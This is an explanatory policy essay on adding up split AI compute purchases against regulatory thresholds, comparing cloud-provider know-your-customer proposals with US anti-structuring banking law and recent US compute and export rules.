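# Tracking total AI compute and API spending split across many small purchases

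## What is being added up and how a purchase can be split

Some rules on artificial intelligence apply only above a certain amount of computing power, or "compute". Compute is counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. Regulators use it as a yardstick because AI models have tended to become more capable as they grow and train on more data, a pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws". Anyone who exceeds a rule's threshold must file a report, identify a customer or obtain a licence, while small users are spared the paperwork. But a large amount of compute can be bought in many small parts, so the threshold works only if someone adds them up.

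A rule might apply to any model whose training used 10^26 operations or more, a threshold the United States has used before. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses as its case study a 2023 presidential order, since revoked, that required reports on training runs above that size. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put an export control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models at the same threshold, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department removed that control in November 2026.

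Suppose a customer buys 200 jobs of 5×10^23 operations each. The total equals the threshold of 10^26, but each job is only 0.5% of it, so a seller who looks at jobs one by one has no reason to question any of them.

Whether the rule applies depends on what the jobs were for. If they trained 200 separate small models, no model comes close to the threshold. If they were stages of a single training run, the rule applies. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total is an upper bound on any one job within it. So a complete total below 10^26 shows that the customer did not cross the threshold, while a total above 10^26 is only a reason to ask what the compute was for.

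### The units and the sellers

Five units turn up in the rules and on the bills, and different parties hold the figures.

| Unit | What it counts | Who has the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Arithmetic that a job performs | The developer, from its own training records; the cloud provider, as an estimate |
| Chip-hour | One chip in use for one hour | The cloud provider or reseller, from billing records |
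| Total processing performance (TPP) | The capacity of a chip, busy or idle | The chip exporter and the data-centre operator |
| Token | A small unit of text that a language model reads or writes | The company that sells access to the model |
| Dollar | The price of any of these | Each seller for its own sales, a card issuer for its own cards, the buyer for everything |

Operations are not normally metered, but a developer can calculate them from the design of its model. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights that trains on about 830 billion tokens accounts for one of the 200 jobs. A cloud provider does not know the number of weights, but it can start from the invoice and multiply the number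 of chips by the hours, the chip's peak speed and a guess at the share of that speed the customer used. Heim and colleagues call the result theoretical compute and distinguish it from empirical measurements, such as counters inside the chip, memory traffic and power draw.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. Heim and colleagues assume that customers use 34 per cent of that peak, so one chip-hour yields about 1.2×10^18 operations. Each job in the example then takes roughly 413,000 chip-hours, and all 200 take about 83 million, which is what about 38,000 chips would provide over 90 days. Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 chips for the same total and period, but at the same rate that many chips would perform about 1.6×10^26 operations. Because estimates can differ this much, a total close to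 the threshold is weak evidence of whether the threshold was crossed.

TPP is a property of the chip, so it stays the same whether the chip trains a model all year or sits in a warehouse. US export controls define it as the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The main control on a single chip begins at 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

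Sellers also differ. A cloud provider owns or operates data centres and rents out the chips in them. A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it on, so the provider's records list the reseller, and only the reseller's records list its customers. If the buyer in the example runs half of its jobs through a reseller, the provider's records show 5×10^25 operations for the buyer and include the other 5×10^25 in the reseller's total, mixed with other customers' purchases.

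A model developer may instead sell answers from a finished model through an API (the interface by which a customer's software sends requests) and bill for them in tokens. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their definition of a compute provider. The card issuer is the party furthest removed from the computing. It has the merchant's name, the date and the amount, but the amount does not show whether the money went on training, tokens or ordinary data storage. Converting dollars into computing operations requires further assumptions about price and hardware.

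### Training a model and running one

During training, a model learns from a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks. A training threshold does not apply to a customer who uses 10^26 operations to run an existing model. Nor does it apply to a customer who buys tokens through an API, however many, because the developer has already trained the model and those training operations count toward the developer's total. A threshold in tokens would miss a customer who rents chips and trains its own model.

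There are reasons to care about compute for both training and deployment. Heim and colleagues note that the compute used to run a model reflects how many copies are running and how fast, which affects how much harm a dangerous model could do. The 2023 order did not cover deployment. A seller also cannot tell the two uses apart just by counting compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is difficult to distinguish large training runs from other AI work at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic.

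One way around the problem is to count all capacity that could serve either purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an export rule in force since 19 November 2026, does this and cites both training and running as concerns. It targets foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, so a data centre that relies on the exemption still has to know what its customers do with the chips.

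### Four choices in every aggregation rule

An aggregation rule specifies which purchases to add together before comparing the total with the threshold. The rule must define the unit, whose purchases to combine, the period covered, and what evidence is enough to combine them.

A more detailed version of the example shows the effect of each choice. The customer runs ten jobs a month for twenty months, beginning in January. It spreads them evenly over four accounts at one cloud provider, and one parent company owns all four account holders. Under a rule that counts operations, combines accounts with the same ultimate owner, sets no time limit and accepts ownership records as proof, the total is the full 10^26 operations.

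The result is different if the limit applies to capacity, the computing power in use at one time, instead of total operations. If each job runs on 750 H100s, it takes about 23 days, and ten jobs at once occupy 7,500 chips, or close to 119 million TPP. The limit in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates to about 750 H100s. A customer from one of the listed countries would therefore be at nearly ten times the limit in the first month, long before its operations came near 10^26. Running one job at a time would keep it just under 12 million TPP, so the limit would not cap its total operations, but the 200th job would finish more than twelve years after the first began.

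The total also depends on whose purchases are combined. If purchases are counted by account, the customer becomes four customers with 2.5×10^25 operations each, and none of them reaches the threshold. The November 2026 rule is based on where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. It also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Which data centres to combine is a separate question. The 12 million TPP may be in one data centre or in several "linked" ones that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the industry should consider commenting on these mechanics.

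A count that restarts each January would include 120 jobs in the first year and 80 in the second, or 6×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations. A rolling eighteen-month window would include at most 180 jobs, or 9×10^25 operations. The window would have to be at least twenty months long to include every job. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2025 included an exception based on the calendar year, which let an exporter send any one final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The number of shipments did not matter if the yearly volume stayed within the limit, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The department has since withdrawn that exception too.

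Seferis and Fist avoid some of the problems with windows by tracking the rate as well as the total. They propose a limit on operations per second low enough that anyone staying under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives a limit of about 10^18 per second. The customer in the example averages almost twice that rate from its first month.

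The choice of evidence is the one most likely to fail in practice. Suppose ownership records tie three of the accounts to the parent company, but no document ties the fourth. The provider can defend a total of only 7.5×10^25 operations. If the rule requires technical proof that jobs belong to the same model, such as data passing between them, and the provider can show it for only 40 jobs, the total drops to 2×10^25. Screening rules can reduce it further. Seferis and Fist suggest a screening threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job, and every job in the example is half that size. A size test alone would exclude all 200, although in their scheme a job can also qualify by its speed or by the bandwidth between its machines.

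The burden of proof can also fall on the party being checked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a data-centre operator who shows that too few unverified operations or chip-hours remain to hide a violation. A customer who proved that 150 of the 200 jobs trained separate small models would leave 2.5×10^25 unexplained, well short of the threshold. The November 2026 rule similarly puts pressure on the supplier. It depends on what the supplier knows, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use when a data centre will not share information about its customers.

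### Hidden totals and scattered ones

Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering AI workloads in order to avoid regulation, by analogy with bank customers who break up large transactions to stay under a reporting limit. They distinguish three forms:

- Jobs may run one after another, each taking up the partly trained model where the last one left it.
- Jobs may run in parallel under different accounts or providers and exchange updates as parts of one training run.
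- A job may carry a disguise, so that training looks like the running of a finished model or like work unrelated to AI.

Papers use the term differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses it only for runs split across several cloud providers, and treats disguise as a separate problem that undermines any defence against splitting. It is unclear how often anyone will try splitting. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that newer training methods, which need less communication between sites, have made the parallel form much more feasible, but describes its likelihood in practice as uncertain.

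Many split purchases are not attempts to avoid a rule. A university or a large company may have dozens of teams, each with its own cloud account, API key and payment card, and nobody in central administration who knows the total. In any one seller's records, these purchases look much like those of a buyer who is deliberately evading a rule. The evasive buyer already knows its total, though, while the university or company would have to work it out.

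That difference affects which records are useful. Heim and colleagues observe that customers can falsify much of the identifying information providers collect, such as names, addresses and card details, but can hardly alter the record of what hardware they used and for how long. Matching names and billing addresses should therefore work fairly well on the university, which has no reason to disguise them. If a buyer is trying to hide, the provider still has reliable usage figures for each account but little reliable evidence that the accounts belong to the same buyer.

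### Who would do the adding

Proposals for closing the gap give the work to four different parties. Heim and colleagues would have cloud providers verify their large customers, estimate the compute each uses, and share enough information to catch a run spread over several providers. A rule on developers would require the company that makes a model to count all the compute used for it, wherever the company bought it. That company knows which jobs belong together, but it also has the most to gain from leaving some out. Under the capacity approach of the November 2026 rule, the chip exporter and the data-centre operator add up the TPP available to companies from the listed countries, and the government decides on licences above the limit. The last proposal would have buyers total their own spending on chips, cloud accounts and tokens. Their finance and purchasing staff would do this, since they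 can ask every team for its bills.

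## How banking law adds up small transactions

Most proposals that rely on sellers to add up purchases borrow from US law against money laundering, which has dealt with split payments for decades. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions, so that investigators can follow money from crime. In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. A bank that takes in or pays out more than that in cash must file a currency transaction report, which names the person at the counter and any person or company they are acting for. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search. Some customers were splitting their cash to avoid the report, so in 1987 the Treasury added a rule on combining smaller transactions.

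### Adding up a day's cash

Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they bring in more than $10,000, or take out more than $10,000, in one business day. Transactions at all of the bank's US branches count together.

Suppose a restaurant's manager deposits $4,500 at one branch on Tuesday morning. A waiter deposits $3,800 at a second branch at noon, and the manager returns to the first branch with $2,900 in the afternoon. All three deposits go into the restaurant's account. None is near $10,000, but together they total $11,200. The bank can tell from its records that all three were made on behalf of the restaurant, so it must file a report.

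| Change to the example | What counts together | Report? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $11,200 in | Yes |
| The manager makes the third deposit at night, after closing | $8,300 on Tuesday, $2,900 on Wednesday | No |
| The third transaction is a withdrawal | $8,300 in, $2,900 out | No |
| The third deposit goes to a different bank | $8,300 at one bank, $2,900 at the other | No |
| One courier makes the three deposits for three unrelated restaurants | $11,200 in, by one person | Yes, if the bank knows it was the same courier |

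Banks find it hard to total the cash each courier deposits, since the courier may not be a customer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 13 banks and credit unions for *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) and found that they interpreted the rule differently. Some recorded the identity of everyone who handed over cash. One large bank started at $500, and three others did not ask below $10,000. A bank that does not ask is unlikely to learn that one courier made all three deposits, so a rule that applies only when a seller knows transactions are linked can reward the seller for not checking.

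Common ownership alone does not settle whether transactions are "by or on behalf of" one person. FinCEN ruled that this depends on all the facts in a case about a Mr Smith, who was the main owner of three businesses and could sign for all their accounts. One account paid the staff of all three. In later guidance, FinCEN stressed that he habitually used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. Under that approach, the parent company with four cloud accounts in the earlier example would not automatically count as one customer. The cloud provider, like a bank, would need some sign that the four account holders operate as one.

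A firm can also know about a customer's multiple transactions when the staff who take the money do not. FinCEN considered a case in which a customer gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer firm and, later the same day, $7,000 to another. Neither agent knew of the other's transaction, but the firm knew of both. FinCEN began its answer with the general rule that the duty to report depends on what the financial institution knows. A cloud provider often lacks this overview of its resellers' customers.

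### Splitting as a crime

A bank adds up only its own transactions, so a customer who visits several banks in a day can stay under $10,000 at each. Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring, even when the cash was obtained legally. Section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code forbids breaking up transactions to evade the reports, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) forbids causing a bank to fail to file a report for the same purpose.

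In the leading case, *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment, so he went to buy cashier's cheques instead. He learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, and bought each cheque from a different bank for less than $10,000, which meant that no bank could have found the total in its own records.

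The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute then punished only people who broke the ban "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. Congress responded within the year by giving the offence its own penalty clause, which left out "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew of the reporting duty and intended to evade it, but ignorance of the structuring law is no longer a defence.

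A similar offence for compute would cover a buyer who splits work among many sellers to stay under a threshold, but not a university whose departments simply buy separately. Prosecutors would have to prove that the buyer knew about the threshold, though. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that even raising the cash threshold could make it harder to show that a suspect knew of it. The cash threshold has stayed the same for more than fifty years, while US compute thresholds have been introduced and dropped within three years.

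The offence can also catch people who only want to keep their personal details private. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers, uneasy about the form, cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones. The bank may then have to report them for suspected structuring, which puts more of their personal information on file than the form would have.

### Suspicion and shared information

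A one-day total misses slower patterns. If the restaurant deposits $9,500 on each of ten business days, it deposits $95,000 without any day's total passing the threshold. Banks report cases like this in suspicious activity reports, which Congress authorised in 1992. The minimum for a report is $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances (Sen. Kennedy's office, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025), but no amount above the minimum triggers a report by itself. A bank must file when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that money comes from crime, that a customer is evading the reporting rules, or that a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Software can flag the ten deposits, but someone has to decide whether they look like evasion or steady takings.

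Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about such customers with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorist financing. They must first notify FinCEN, and they may not disclose the suspicious activity reports themselves. Sharing is voluntary and does not combine the banks' totals for reporting. If two banks discover that a customer deposited $6,000 at each on the same day, neither has to file a currency transaction report, although either may file a suspicious activity report. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 identified better legal authority for this sharing as an area for reform, but FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 on banks' compliance programmes does not address it, as Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* points out.

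### What the reports cost and who reads them

Financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). GAO found that law enforcement had used FinCEN's portal to open only 5.4 per cent of the 167 million currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. In 2023 alone, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of them, counting both the portal and most of the agencies' own systems. These figures are only a rough guide to how much the reports are used, because an investigator can read a summary on the search screen without opening the report, or download thousands of reports and never look at them.

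The reports can be useful despite the low share, because investigators search them as a database when they already have a name. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 per cent of law enforcement agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90 per cent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent said they could have done so about as efficiently.

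Figures from the IRS, the federal tax agency, fit the same pattern. In fiscal year 2025, a main subject appeared in currency transaction reports in nearly 67 per cent of its criminal investigations, while 11.7 per cent began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing of any kind. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the system, attributes the 11.7 per cent to suspicious activity reports alone and says a further 9.2 per cent began with currency transaction reports. On either account, the filings help investigate known suspects far more often than they help find new ones.

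Adding up transactions can make a report harder to use. One large bank told GAO of reports naming more than 750 people or businesses, and some investigators said that large combined reports mix unrelated transactions and obscure the money trail. Agencies opened 52 per cent of the reports that named more than 50 parties, against 2.3 per cent of those that named one to five, but GAO cautions that this may only be because a long list of names matches more searches. A cloud provider's report on a reseller with hundreds of customers would also mix unrelated purchases and make the spending harder to trace.

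Estimates of the cost of filing a report vary widely. FinCEN assumes each one takes about eight minutes, and GAO used that figure to derive an average cost of $3.40. Three bank and credit union representatives thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, but others put the cost at between $10 and $81, largely because of manual checks. At $3.40 to $81 each, the 20.9 million reports filed in fiscal year 2023 would have cost between about $71 million and $1.7 billion in total. Banks can exempt some low-risk customers, such as listed companies, but larger banks told GAO that they seldom do, because documenting an exemption costs more than filing the reports.

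The benefit of adding up small transactions is harder to measure than the cost. Many officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid currency transaction reports and expose themselves by doing so. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. Nobody knows how many of these were real attempts at evasion or how many other attempts went unnoticed, so the share of deliberate splitting that banks catch is unclear. GAO also found that FinCEN had no performance goals specific to the reports.

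The threshold is still $10,000. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65 per cent. However, an estimated 76 per cent of law enforcement agencies thought an increase would hurt their work. The U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a Senate bill from October, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. In September 2026, the Treasury was also considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

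FinCEN has lowered the threshold in some places. Until March 2027, certain money-services businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. In 2024, FinCEN agreed with GAO that it should simplify the aggregation rule, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

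### Finding the owner behind a company

Adding up transactions "on behalf of" one person is difficult when that person acts through companies. Congress tried to help with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned or controlled them. FinCEN began collecting the information in early 2024, but in March 2025 it exempted US companies, which made up more than 99 per cent of the entities required to report, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

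The exemption is now permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the final rule on 11 August 2026, along with a plan to delete what US persons had already filed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report. GAO reported in 2026 that searches by the six federal agencies in a pilot of the database had fallen sharply from October 2024, and that three of the six had left the pilot.

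Banks must still identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that is a customer, plus one person who runs it. Changes FinCEN proposed in November 2026 would keep both requirements, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*. Five partners with 20 per cent each would all fall below the ownership threshold. A bank has to verify that a named owner is a real person, but it may generally take the customer's word that this person owns the company. A cloud provider that copied these checks would therefore rely on the customer's own statement and, for a US company, would have no federal register to compare it with.

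### From cash to compute

Parts of the banking model transfer well to cloud computing. Like a bank, a cloud provider records what each customer uses and can total it across its own sites. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim drew on this similarity in their 2023 proposal that compute providers identify large customers. Cloud providers and banks also can't see what a customer does elsewhere. In banking, the structuring offence and information sharing address this gap.

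But a cash total is enough to determine whether a report is due. The restaurant's $11,200 is reportable whatever the money was for, whereas 10^26 operations count toward a training threshold only if they trained one model. Compute also has to be added up over months or years rather than a single day. The customer with 200 jobs over twenty months averages about 1.6×10^23 operations a day, less than 0.2 per cent of the threshold, so a one-day rule would miss them. Whoever keeps the count must also decide which accounts belong together throughout that period.

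Cash also has a single unit, so a bank can simply add deposits from two branches. A provider cannot add chip-hours to tokens without making assumptions about hardware and models. Converting everything to dollars would make the addition easy, but a fixed threshold would become stricter or looser as prices change. Inflation has made the $10,000 rule stricter because $10,000 buys less than it used to. If the price of computing falls, a fixed dollar threshold for compute becomes looser because a customer can buy more operations without reaching it.

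Many compute sellers also face less oversight than banks. Government examiners check whether banks comply, and the duty to report cash extends well beyond banks. *§ 1010.330 Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires almost any business that receives more than $10,000 in cash, in one transaction or several related ones, to report it. Outside the export rule of November 2026, many cloud providers and resellers have no general duty to total what a customer buys, and no examiner checks whether they do.

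## The case for cloud providers identifying customers and adding up their use

One argument for having cloud providers add up each customer's use is that they would keep billing records even if no law required them. A provider can also cut off a customer's access at any time, whereas an exporter has no control over a chip it has already shipped.

Few companies buy or sell compute on the scale of a frontier training run. Lennart Heim, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, made this point in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a comment to the Commerce Department. They estimated that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million, assuming H100s at $5 an hour. They thought that fewer than a dozen developers trained on that scale, and that anyone who wanted more than 512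 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Each of the 200 jobs in the earlier example occupies 750 chips, so even the first would have gone through a sales team. But the 512 figure dates from a chip shortage, and when chips are plentiful, a customer may be able to order that many without talking to anyone.

### Know-your-customer checks for large buyers

The same two researchers had published a full scheme two months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). It adapted the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking, in which a seller verifies who a customer is and who owns it.

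The scheme begins with a threshold in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, so that only a handful of models would qualify. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because it might have to fall as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, or rise if society becomes better at handling the risks. In their later comment, Egan and Heim accepted 10^26 operations as a starting point, because this was more than any existing model had used but within reach of the next generation.

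The provider then keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and converts it to operations. A large contract usually states the amount of compute in advance, so the provider can run the checks before the work begins. When use builds up gradually, the provider sets warnings, for example at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access.

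In the earlier example, the customer runs ten jobs a month for twenty months through four accounts. If the provider has linked the accounts, the first warning comes in the tenth month and the second in the sixteenth. If it counts each account separately, no warning comes, because every account finishes at 25 per cent of the threshold.

A customer's total usually includes more than one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training itself, because developers test and refine as they go. A customer could reach the 10^26 threshold while building a model whose training used only a quarter of that. Reaching the threshold only triggers a check, so an honest customer who is overcounted would have to do some paperwork.

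For the identity check, the customer supplies proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors and board members, along with the names, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. The provider compares these details with government registers. It also asks in broad terms what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it. Egan and Heim expected companies to already have most of this information, since their banks ask for it too. They concede that the stated purpose is hard to verify.

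The provider keeps a record whenever it supplies or refuses compute above the threshold, but it reports only customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government defines. The profile might include being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having owners with strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unexplained source, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need. These reports are more like banks' suspicious activity reports than their currency transaction reports, and far fewer should go unread.

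Penalties also affect compliance. Egan and Heim note that US regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 caused reports to rise sharply, but also led more customers to evade reporting. Egan and Heim's scheme would let the government order a provider to cut off a customer, and they suggest paying employees who report violations.

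Egan and Heim propose that each provider look for single buyers posing as several customers, which providers probably do already to stop people getting round their terms of service. To catch buyers who split purchases across providers, the providers would share information. US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other about their customers, so the government would have to publish guidance or Congress would have to pass a law. In an encouraging precedent, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

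Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if a customer appears under the same name or number on both lists. Egan and Heim relied on the federal register of beneficial owners to identify buyers who hide behind shell companies, but the register no longer covers US companies. The other safeguard they proposed, spot checks by a government team, is still possible because so few customers buy on this scale.

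### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, expanded the scheme to give providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. Adding up purchases would miss someone who steals a finished model, because the thief doesn't have to buy the compute to train it. Heim and colleagues judge that good providers can stop opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers.

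Keeping records is the easiest role for providers, because they already store most of what regulators would want. They keep data on each customer's identity, hardware and hours of use, and normally hand over details only when the law compels them to. If a model caused harm, investigators could then trace who trained it. Governments could also receive anonymous totals to help them plan.

A provider acting as a verifier confirms who the customer is, estimates the compute used and checks whether the activity matches what the customer says it is doing. If the customer in the example says that its 200 jobs trained 200 small models, the provider compares that claim with the pattern of use. How well the provider can recognise parts of one training run is a separate technical question. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently confirm which model a customer ran or what data it used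 without looking at confidential code or data.

A provider can enforce the rules simply by closing an account. It could also refuse further compute until the customer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. It cannot yet block one model while leaving the rest of the customer's work alone, because that would require inspecting the customer's workloads.

Relying on providers to count computing use assumes that they are independent of their customers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft had close financial ties to OpenAI, as Amazon had to Anthropic. Both partners gain from rapid progress, so both have a reason to under-report. Providers' counts are therefore least reliable for some of the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues propose treating a company's internal use like a customer's and adding outside inspections, protection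 for whistleblowers and possibly licences for providers.

### Would evasion take more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues also argue that a well-placed threshold makes it impractical to split a training run across providers. A new generation of models generally needs about ten times the training compute of the last one to be meaningfully better. If the threshold is set just above the compute used for today's models, the next generation will exceed it roughly tenfold. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold at every provider would then need more than ten providers with enough chips, and would have to keep all of them from noticing.

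Under those assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations divided equally among eleven providers would put about 9×10^25 at each, just under a threshold of 10^26. At the rate used earlier, each provider would have to supply around 35,000 H100s for 90 days. Few could do so, and an order that large would attract attention for commercial reasons alone.

But the number depends heavily on the size of the run and on how well each provider links accounts. The table gives the smallest number of providers at which an evenly split run would stay below a threshold of 10^26.

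| Size of the run | Each provider links all of a buyer's accounts | Each provider also investigates at 50 per cent | Each provider misses the link between four accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3×10^26 operations | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 10^27 operations | 11 | 21 | 3 |

Adding up each customer's use therefore protects well against a run far above the threshold but gives little protection against one that only just crosses it. It also depends on reliable account linking. With four unlinked accounts at each provider, a customer would need only three providers instead of eleven. Early warnings raise that number again, so the 50 per cent mark in Egan and Heim's scheme is more useful than it first appears.

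Better training methods weaken the argument as well. If developers learn to build the same model with 3×10^26 operations instead of 10^27, they can split the run across only four providers. Regulators can lower the threshold, but then more ordinary customers have to go through the checks. Keeping the threshold fixed while models grow also subjects more ordinary customers to checks, but it makes splitting harder, since a run of 10^28 operations would need more than a hundred providers.

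Heim and colleagues add that working across many providers would slow a run down. Parallel jobs would slow down more than sequential ones, since each stage in a sequence can use one provider's fast internal network. Sequential jobs would still lose time because each stage must wait for the previous one to finish. The newer training methods described earlier reduce the slowdown for parallel jobs.

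### Watching use below the threshold

A threshold can miss split purchases, so Heim and Egan, in their comment, advise the Commerce Department to watch smaller amounts too. US cloud providers would report every six months how much AI compute they had contracted to each geographic region, and the department would look for changes. For instance, a jump in small purchases by Chinese companies might mean that developers were splitting large runs, or that they were sending routine work abroad to free their own chips for training.

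The reports would cost little because providers already track sales by region. They would go only to the government, so no provider would see a competitor's figures, which eases the antitrust problem. But a regional total does not identify individual customers. The customer in the example runs 60 jobs in six months, for a total of 3×10^25 operations. That might stand out in a country with little AI development but would be hard to see in one with a lot.

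The comment therefore adds a second measure aimed at individual customers. Providers would again use private set intersection, this time to share information on customers approaching the threshold and learn whether they were also buying heavily elsewhere. This would catch a buyer who comes close to the threshold at two large providers. It would miss a buyer who spreads the same work over ten providers and is not close to the threshold at any of them. To catch that buyer, providers would have to compare much smaller customers, which would make the scheme less narrowly targeted.

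### Attempts to make it law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 took up parts of the idea a few days after Egan and Heim published. The order set the 10^26 reporting threshold for developers and told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report training runs of that size by foreign customers. The rules for foreign customers relied on emergency economic powers, as the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) set out. Heim and colleagues observe that these powers apply only to foreign customers, so the order gave providers no similar duty to identify American ones.

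The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. It applied to clusters with a peak of more than 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. About 101,000 H100s reach that peak, and running at 34 per cent of it they would complete 10^26 operations in 34 days. A cluster of 38,000 H100s could do the same in 90 days but would not have had to be reported. Heim and colleagues accept that the test would miss some clusters able to train frontier models.

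A developer's report covered the whole training run, so splitting the run among accounts or providers should not have affected the duty to report. The cluster test added up machines rather than purchases, so a customer renting parts of several clusters would not have appeared in it. The duty to report foreign runs came closest to counting use by customer, but the order did not require providers to combine their figures. Heim and colleagues list information sharing among the additions a fuller scheme would need.

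The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule drew on both the Biden order and Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021 to act against foreign hackers who rent American servers. The White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives* (2021) describes the Trump order. Under the proposed rule, providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks, would have had to verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the rule would have covered even free trials.

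Under the proposal, US resellers would have counted as providers, as Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) explains. Providers would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identification programmes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) reports that Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted customers from certain countries.

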